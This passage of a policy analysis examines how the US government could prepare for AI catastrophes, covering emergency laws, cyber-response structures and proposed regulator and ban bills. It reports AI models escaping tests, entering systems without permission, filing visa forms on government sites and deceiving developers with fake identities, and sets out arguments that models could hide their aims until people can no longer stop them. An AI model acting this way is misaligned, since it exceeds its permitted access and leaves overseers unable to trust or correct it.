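The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible bodies to act) and joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. They did not necessarily help in every scenario, but if the result holds up, a government could begin work on both before its members agree on how much risk to accept.

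Under the decisive-only rule, by contrast, mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, or about one scenario. Containing a deployed model did so in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Although coordination was useful in many kinds of crisis, containment mattered more in the fewer cases where it was useful.

For loss of control, the results weaken the claim that governments can prepare cheaply and gradually. In some of these scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so the whole response could fail if any one of them were missing. A government that had named a lead agency and held some exercises might still have almost no working response. Loss-of-control scenarios also had the widest gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise, at 62%, compared with 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and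 36% for cyber threats. This is probably because public health and cybersecurity agencies already exist, while few institutions have ever had to regain control of a piece of software.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps before any crisis. Governments should name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and where possible the office within it. They should also check whether they have working contacts with AI companies, technology suppliers and allied regulators. In the United States, CISA would be an obvious choice to lead on cyberattacks, but no agency is an obvious fit for loss of control. CAISI understands the models but does not run emergency operations, CISA defends networks, and the FBI investigates crimes.

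The paper rightly calls its rankings illustrative. No government has ever contained an escaped frontier model, so a score for doing it is an informed guess. The rankings also depend on the choice of scenarios, which are all weighted equally, and another team might choose different ones. Finishing the table would take 65 × 28 = 1,820 sets of ratings, multiplied by the number of experts rating each one. The ratings assume a generic, competent government, so they cannot show what the United States specifically lacks. The method also does not identify when a government should start paying for an expensive capability.

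### What US law already allows

The United States can rely partly on its existing emergency laws, most of which Congress wrote with hurricanes, wars and hostile states in mind.

The Stafford Act of 1988 is the main law behind FEMA's work. It lets the president declare an emergency or a major disaster, usually after a governor asks, and then send money, supplies and staff to help state emergency offices. This aid would help people in a blackout whatever its cause. But the Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so a blackout caused by hacking does not clearly qualify. The president could still declare an emergency, a broader category that usually brings less aid. The Act deals with the consequences of an incident and does not give FEMA power to make a developer or cloud provider shut down a model.

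The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more influence over companies through three titles, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them. After an AI-driven attack on the power grid, for example, officials could use it to get replacement transformers ahead of other customers. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII allows voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of company executives who can enter government service in an emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, also used the Act to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

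The Act mainly helps the government get more of something sooner. It is much less clear that the government could use it to make a company stop an activity, such as running a dangerous model. Title I may also become harder to use, because in April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters declared under the Stafford Act, and public health emergencies. An AI-driven blackout would not normally be a natural disaster or a public health emergency, so under the bill the president would first have to declare a national emergency.

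Most of the Act's powers also keep expiring. The main ones had lapsed when CNAS completed its report in November 2025. Congress later revived them, and in December 2025 it moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move the date again, to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that both chambers passed the September 2026 stopgap funding law, which includes a set of such extensions. A plan that relies on the Act therefore needs an alternative for the weeks when its powers have lapsed.

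Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use more than 130 powers already in other laws. Presidents have most often used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, invoking it in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 law, according to CNAS. It lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreign people and organisations. The Commerce Department relied on it when proposing that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

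This law could help if a foreign government stole a model's weights and rented American servers to run them. The law would be much harder to apply to a model that escaped from an American company, because the threat has to come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Copies running on foreign servers might meet that test, but lawyers could spend days arguing about it.

### The cyber response system

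The United States already has a system for responding to major cyberattacks, and CNAS suggests it as a model for AI. A 2016 presidential directive set up the Cyber Response Group, in which senior officials from across the national security agencies meet regularly to settle policy and prepare for incidents. During a serious attack, the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the operational response, as it did after the 2020 SolarWinds breach, when hackers got into government networks through a software supplier. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers, CISA helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

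The same roles would be useful in many AI incidents, but an escaped model complicates them. There may be no attacker to arrest. The developer may be both under investigation and best able to stop the attack, and its lawyers may advise its engineers to say as little as possible. A biological threat would need different agencies altogether.

CISA can also issue emergency directives. In 2024 it gave civilian federal agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product. But these directives do not cover military and intelligence systems, and CISA can only encourage private utilities to follow them.

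Companies' willingness to share information partly depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields what they tell the government from public records requests and lawsuits. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress later restored it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee draft moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. A company that discovers an embarrassing incident should not have to check whether this protection is still in force before calling CISA.

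### Laws and plans that cover AI catastrophes

Congress came closer to requiring a plan for AI catastrophes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks over the following 30 years. Besides pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, the assessment must cover accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technologies. FEMA must then add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to the federal government's operational plans, and Homeland Security must lead an exercise to test it. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in 2024, with AI as one of its six hazards.

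The Act already requires a risk assessment, a plan and an exercise, much of what supporters of emergency planning want. Its main weakness for AI is that it requires a new assessment only every ten years. It also concentrates on keeping people alive after a catastrophe, and does not make anyone responsible for stopping a model that is still causing one.

A proposal from June 2026 dealt more directly with AI. Representative Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the annual defence bill. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the amendment defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. Under the amendment, the Defense Department would:

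- run classified and unclassified exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis;
- write response plans that explain how it would work with developers, operators of large computing clusters and other officials;
- identify gaps in its legal powers, staff and relationships that could prevent it from carrying out those plans.

The last task is especially useful because a department can write a plan that relies on powers it does not have. The amendment would also require a report to Congress within 180 days and annual reports after that. But the amendment covers only the Defense Department, while CISA and FEMA would handle much of the response to a domestic blackout. Much of it concerns competition with China and countermeasures against Chinese military AI, which could take staff and attention away from preparing for accidents at American companies.

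China's national emergency plan of February 2025 covers the whole government and lists AI security. AI plans could also use China's general emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law sorts disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four levels of severity, and higher levels of government take charge of the more serious ones.

Still, inclusion on a list does not establish whom an engineer in Shanghai should call when a model escapes. Many of the details that Zhang and colleagues discuss, such as blameless investigations, are recommendations rather than current practice. The United States, by contrast, has detailed procedures for cyberattacks and natural disasters but no comparable plan for an AI emergency.

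### Would anyone use the plans?

Critics of emergency planning can point to many plans that agencies neglected. The federal government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years, though cyberattacks changed a great deal in that time. It published a draft update in late 2024 but had not completed it by November 2025, according to CNAS. Mengesha and colleagues report that the scenarios from the 2000s also kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

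But officials do use some plans. The government used its 2016 arrangements to respond to SolarWinds four years later, and the 2024 exercises led to new guidance within months. In both cases, people had kept working on the subject between emergencies. The Cyber Response Group had been meeting regularly, and CISA had held two exercises in four months.

Mengesha and colleagues propose "pre-agreed signposts", events that oblige the government to review its plans. AISI's December 2026 cyber test would have been a good signpost because it made older risk analyses out of date. If the government had agreed on it beforehand, agencies could have been required to review their AI plans as soon as the results came out, even if nobody in charge was paying attention.

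Britain also tests its general response capabilities. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 and, for the first time, included a "red team" to look for weaknesses. But no British body is responsible for working out what the whole government needs for an AI crisis. Someone needs to be responsible for regular reviews and their budget.

Emergency plans could also make people feel safer than they are. A minister who has seen a detailed plan for an AI emergency may be less willing to support stricter rules for developers. Realistic exercises are the best remedy because they show officials where the plan fails. Officials might learn, for example, that none of them has the power to make a cloud provider cut off an escaped model. The agencies could then ask the company for a voluntary agreement, but if it refused, they would have to ask Congress for that power.

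## A permanent federal regulator with binding powers

Supporters of a permanent regulator argue that coordination fails unless someone can demand information from developers, set safety standards and order companies to fix problems. They want Congress to grant these powers before an emergency, to a body that outlasts any one president.

### Why supporters want binding rules

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations made this case in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for safety standards that the government writes and can enforce, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and a federal floor instead of full preemption. The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

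The organisations' main evidence was the series of incidents that summer. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their safety promises.

Competition makes this worse. A company that reports a problem risks bad publicity and a delayed launch, which a rival may avoid by keeping quiet. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications drew a warning from the Super Intelligence Force, but a company that had hidden a similar incident would not have been warned. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, makes keeping quiet risky too.

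Members of both parties have made similar arguments. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself." Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

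The incidents are evidence that voluntary reporting misses things, but weaker evidence that a regulator would catch what it misses. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, as with OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in. In a case like that, a regulator would help only if it could also require companies to monitor their models or could send in its own inspectors.

### The main plans

The consulting firm Gladstone AI made an early proposal for a federal AI regulator in 2024. Several newer plans are now competing for attention:

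- **An enlarged CAISI.** A policy memo, Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes turning CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+" with direct access to the president.
- **OpenAI's blueprint.** On 2 June 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which recommends a permanent CAISI and mandatory testing of the most capable models.
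- **The Hawley–Blumenthal bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in 2025. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September of that year, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).
- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They moved its safety rules into a separate bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July and the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
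- **Trahan's revision.** Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require more incident reports. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.

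| Plan | Home department | What triggers action | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISI | Commerce | A severe AI threat to national security | Warn the president directly |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Commerce | The planned release of a highly capable model | Require a test, but not block release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | The planned release of a model above a computing threshold | Require a test, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
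| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Training above a computing threshold; an imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders | Suspend a model temporarily |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | A serious and immediate danger, for emergency powers | Stop a dangerous model |

### Who would have to report, and when

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every such developer must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious incidents, and larger companies have additional duties.

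A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in such spending must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

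The stricter duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory could spend billions of dollars and still avoid them because it had little revenue. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one has been hurt.

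It is less clear whether the visa forms would have counted, because the bill does not define "loss of control". A narrow reading could leave out many near misses, as California's threshold left out the Hugging Face break-in.

Another reason OpenAI's plan would not have covered that break-in is that it would require reports only on incidents involving deployed models, and these agents were still being tested. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and normally requires large developers to send the government a quarterly summary of the risks it poses.

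The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers submit their most powerful models for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing could stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but it might come too late if the model escaped during development.

### What officials could order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisation would inspect the largest developers at least every six months and recommend corrections. A developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have a week after that to judge whether the plan was enough. A developer that failed to answer or misled the government could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations. Commerce might be able to close this gap by writing regulations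 on when corrective action is mandatory.

The standard for these inspections is also fairly loose, since it accepts a model's safety measures if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, and the people who would benefit may not be the ones who would suffer the disaster.

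In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary would have much stronger powers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how they would work:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
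3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Companies that disobey could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

These orders would work well against a company that refused to switch off a dangerous model, but they may not work as well once the model has escaped. An order restricts what the developer does with its model and binds anyone who knowingly takes part. A cloud provider that discovers escaped copies on its servers is not obviously taking part. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could prevent other agencies from using their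 existing emergency powers.

Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But these shutdowns would not reach copies of a system that had escaped and were running on rented servers.

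OpenAI would give officials less power. CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but Congress could also make the tests meaningless by underfunding CAISI.

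Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would begin with testing and leave the permanent system for later. It requires a recommendation to Congress within 360 days, which could include licences for developers or a new agency. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, nationalisation is also among the possible ways to manage superintelligence. Testing first would give Congress better evidence before it designed a regulator, but Congress would then have to pass a second law.

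Senate negotiators have discussed going further than OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' September draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

### Money and independence

The Federation of American Scientists' memo estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times CAISI's current budget. The enlarged CAISI would need 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing centre.

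The security matters because some tests require the model's weights, and a government building that held them would attract foreign spies. The cluster could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus. According to the memo, reaching full capacity would take at least 18 months, so even if work began in January 2027, the centre would not be ready before mid-2028.

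OpenAI asks for "sufficient funding" but gives no figure. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme could use the Energy Department's existing laboratories and supercomputers. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the registry. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill does little to set up the office meant to run the new system. This is a serious weakness, since the office would have to write regulations, license verifiers and review every incident report from developers.

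None of the Commerce-based plans would create a separate commission like the SEC. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security to run the system. The Secretary could issue or cancel emergency orders without the under secretary's agreement. This keeps the chain of command short but leaves the most important decision to a politician. Commerce also has a stake in the industry's success. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a customer suspected of chip smuggling. The department says it followed proper procedure.

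The enlarged CAISI would have better access to the president. Its director could submit warnings for the President's Daily Brief, a secret intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. But the memo mostly leaves binding powers, such as subpoenas and compulsory access to models, for the White House to study later. In the meantime, developers would still choose whether to give CAISI access to their models.

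### When a safety claim fails

Most of these plans need a list of events that count as incidents, and a list can miss something new. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests instead that developers should have to say in advance why a model is safe. They would then have to report anything that weakens their argument.

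1. **Make the case.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Each claim needs evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training attack a power station, and support this with a human uplift study.
2. **Check events against the claims.** Any event that weakens a claim is an incident, even if nobody gets hurt.
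3. **Notify the government.** The developer tells a designated agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, by emergency phone line or on a standard form.
4. **Contain the danger.** If necessary, the agency coordinates companies and other government bodies to limit the harm.
5. **Investigate.** Once the immediate danger is over, the agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model to find out why the safeguards failed.
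6. **Change the rules.** The agency can order the developer, and any others with the same weakness, to improve their safety procedures.

Ortega gives the example of a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that users could not trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, so the misuse counts as an incident. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out. Officials warn the grid company and give the attacker's details to the police. The investigation starts 20 days after the report and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's filter. The agency then orders developers to test new models against similar tricks before releasing them. Developers that had not considered deceptive emails must add them to their safety cases.

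One advantage is that companies do much of the thinking before a crisis, so engineers can compare an event with a written claim instead of arguing about whether it could plausibly lead to a disaster. Other dangerous industries also report problems that have not hurt anyone. American laboratories, for example, must report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill. Regulators can apply what they learn from such reports to a whole industry. After a commuter plane crashed in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration raised the flying experience required of airline co-pilots to 1,500 hours.

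Developers could try to avoid having to report incidents by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be and how hard a company must look for problems. The second question is especially important because the 24-hour period begins only when the company discovers the incident.

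Ortega's plan also covers only public models, although he notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use. Suppose Anthropic had claimed in such a case that a model under test could not reach live government websites. The first visa application would have disproved the claim, and Anthropic would have had to report this within a day of finding out. Under the FRONTIER Act, its lawyers would first have had to decide whether the model was out of control.

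### Capture, delay, expertise and competition

Critics of regulation often warn of capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to police. AI companies are already trying to influence the law, through OpenAI's blueprint and a draft bill from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. If a model were attacking power companies, the extra hours in court could allow serious damage.

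Verifiers may also be lenient with the developers who hire them. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence and let Commerce revoke their licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on their independence every year. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct. This may persuade more firms to do the work, but a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

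A new regulator would also take time to set up. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the main regulations. Even if it licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would have until August 2028 to hire one. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and frontier models could change considerably in the meantime. Supporters can reply that the emergency powers do not depend on most of these regulations, so the Secretary could use them much sooner.

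Expertise may be harder to get than time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* starts from the same problem but argues that licensing private verifiers would attract money and talent to the few small organisations that now do the best independent testing. That could increase the supply of experts over several years, but at first the government, the verifiers and the AI companies would compete for the same people. Commerce would need some of them just to tell good verifiers from bad ones. OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists' memo both recommend special hiring rules and higher pay.

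Binding federal powers could also hurt American competitiveness. Obernolte argues that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an inspection every six months. A 90-day suspension would hurt much more, because a rival might use that time to catch up. The bill limits this risk by requiring evidence of an imminent catastrophe and allowing a quick appeal. If the evidence is good, avoiding mass deaths justifies losing three months of sales. If officials act on a false alarm, the company may never recover its lead, and the next Secretary may be too cautious to use the power.

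### A new Congress and the same president

The November 2026 elections made a regulator more likely, though still far from certain. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Trump will still be president, and he has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help before a bill reached the president. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan may lose some of the Republicans if she goes ahead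 without Obernolte.

One way to win Trump's signature would be to combine safety rules with things he already wants. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Democrats could look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers subjects such as protecting children and preventing higher electricity bills. But he warned that it may be hard to do this while convincing voters that the law deals with all their concerns. Democrats also disagree about how far to go, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a safety agency exists.

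Committees are another obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June discussion draft was split into 11 bills because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed it. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

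A special committee on AI could bring these bills together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. The choice of regulator could worsen the competition between committees, because different committees would have a claim to oversee it depending on whether it was in Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

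All the bills now before Congress will expire when the next Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The parts that require disclosure and outside audits may have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates already support them. Lawmakers had not reached a similar agreement on the power to stop a model.

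## Halting development until safeguards exist

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could suspend a model if they had evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Supporters of a halt think such evidence may come too late, so they want companies to stop building more capable models now.

Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He meant AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

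### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known advocates of a halt. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want and then test the result, rather than writing its goals directly. A model could pass the tests with aims that nobody intended, and a very capable one would have reason to hide those aims until people could no longer stop it. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious accident with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

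MIRI has advised the government on more than a ban. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* told the Trump administration that AI poses "existential risks to humanity". It discussed coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI, but also keeping America's lead in technology. MIRI argued that its recommendations would improve AI governance whatever officials thought about the risk of extinction.

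Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, rely more on recent events. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Sanders's office cited three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered without permission, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that his office also said the big developers had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, though it decided for itself when to stop and restart.

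Sen. Bernie Sanders said of a society racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes," in the sponsors' statement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Casar complained in the announcement from Sanders's office that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

These incidents show that developers cannot always keep a model inside a test. They are weaker evidence for MIRI's larger claim, because people regained control and no model is known to have pursued a long-term plan of its own. MIRI can reply that people's success in stopping today's models is little evidence that they could stop much more capable ones.

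The disagreement is largely about how much warning people will get. If dangerous systems are still several generations away, developers can keep building, study smaller failures and stop later. If the next generation could permanently escape human control, they have to stop before training it. Nobody knows how to tell these situations apart reliably, and a halt is the only one of the four positions that does not depend on noticing the danger in time.

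### What the bill would ban

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not they are better than people at anything else.

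*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released in early September, used a wider definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the early definition might have banned a product that was already on sale. The later definition uses "exceeds" and "most" instead, which makes this less likely.

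Under both definitions, a developer may not know that a model has prohibited capabilities until after training it, and by then the developer has already broken the law. There is also no safe way to test whether a system could overthrow humanity.

The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement.

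Officials can test for these abilities much earlier, but existing models may already have some of them. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. If that counts as the ability to deceive humans, a ban that seems to cover only hypothetical machines could also cover models people use every day. A narrower test, such as whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, would cover fewer products but might miss early signs of trouble.

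### The pause and its computing limit

The temporary halt would start immediately and apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that, until the halt ended, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour.

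This limit is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which applies above 10²⁶ operations. It is also well below the frontier, so the pause would cover many models that are no longer among the most capable. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level, and there must be more now.

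A low limit still makes some sense, because training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Then a training run at the limit would take:

- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time, or about 7 million hours;
- 7 million hours × $2 = $14 million.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the same model with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below the limit and would cost less than $2 million even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is uncertain. With the researchers' range of 5 to 14 months, the developer would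 need between about a third and a twenty-eighth of the original computing power.

Under the bill, the head of the new department would adjust the limit every year. To keep up with an eight-month halving time, the limit would have to fall by about 65% a year, to 3.5 × 10²⁴ after the first year. Each cut would extend the limit to smaller companies and perhaps university laboratories. If officials kept the limit unchanged to avoid this, developers could build increasingly dangerous models below it.

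The ban on modifications could also make public models less safe. When users find a new jailbreak for a public model, the developer often fine-tunes the model to resist it, but a literal reading of the pause would forbid this. Congress could make an exception for safety repairs, though companies might then try to pass off other improvements as repairs.

### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

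The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear safety rules. The Federation of American Scientists' memo allowed 18 months or more to enlarge CAISI, an office that already exists, so setting up a new department could take even longer.

The president would also have a lot of control over the pause. Because the bill makes a "fully staffed" department a condition for ending the pause, a president who wanted it to continue could leave jobs empty, while one who opposed it could quickly fill them with people willing to write weak rules. An end date that Congress could extend, or a list of safeguards that companies must demonstrate, would be harder to manipulate.

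After the pause, a company that wanted to build an advanced model would have to:

1. get a charter, which is a licence to build or sell advanced AI;
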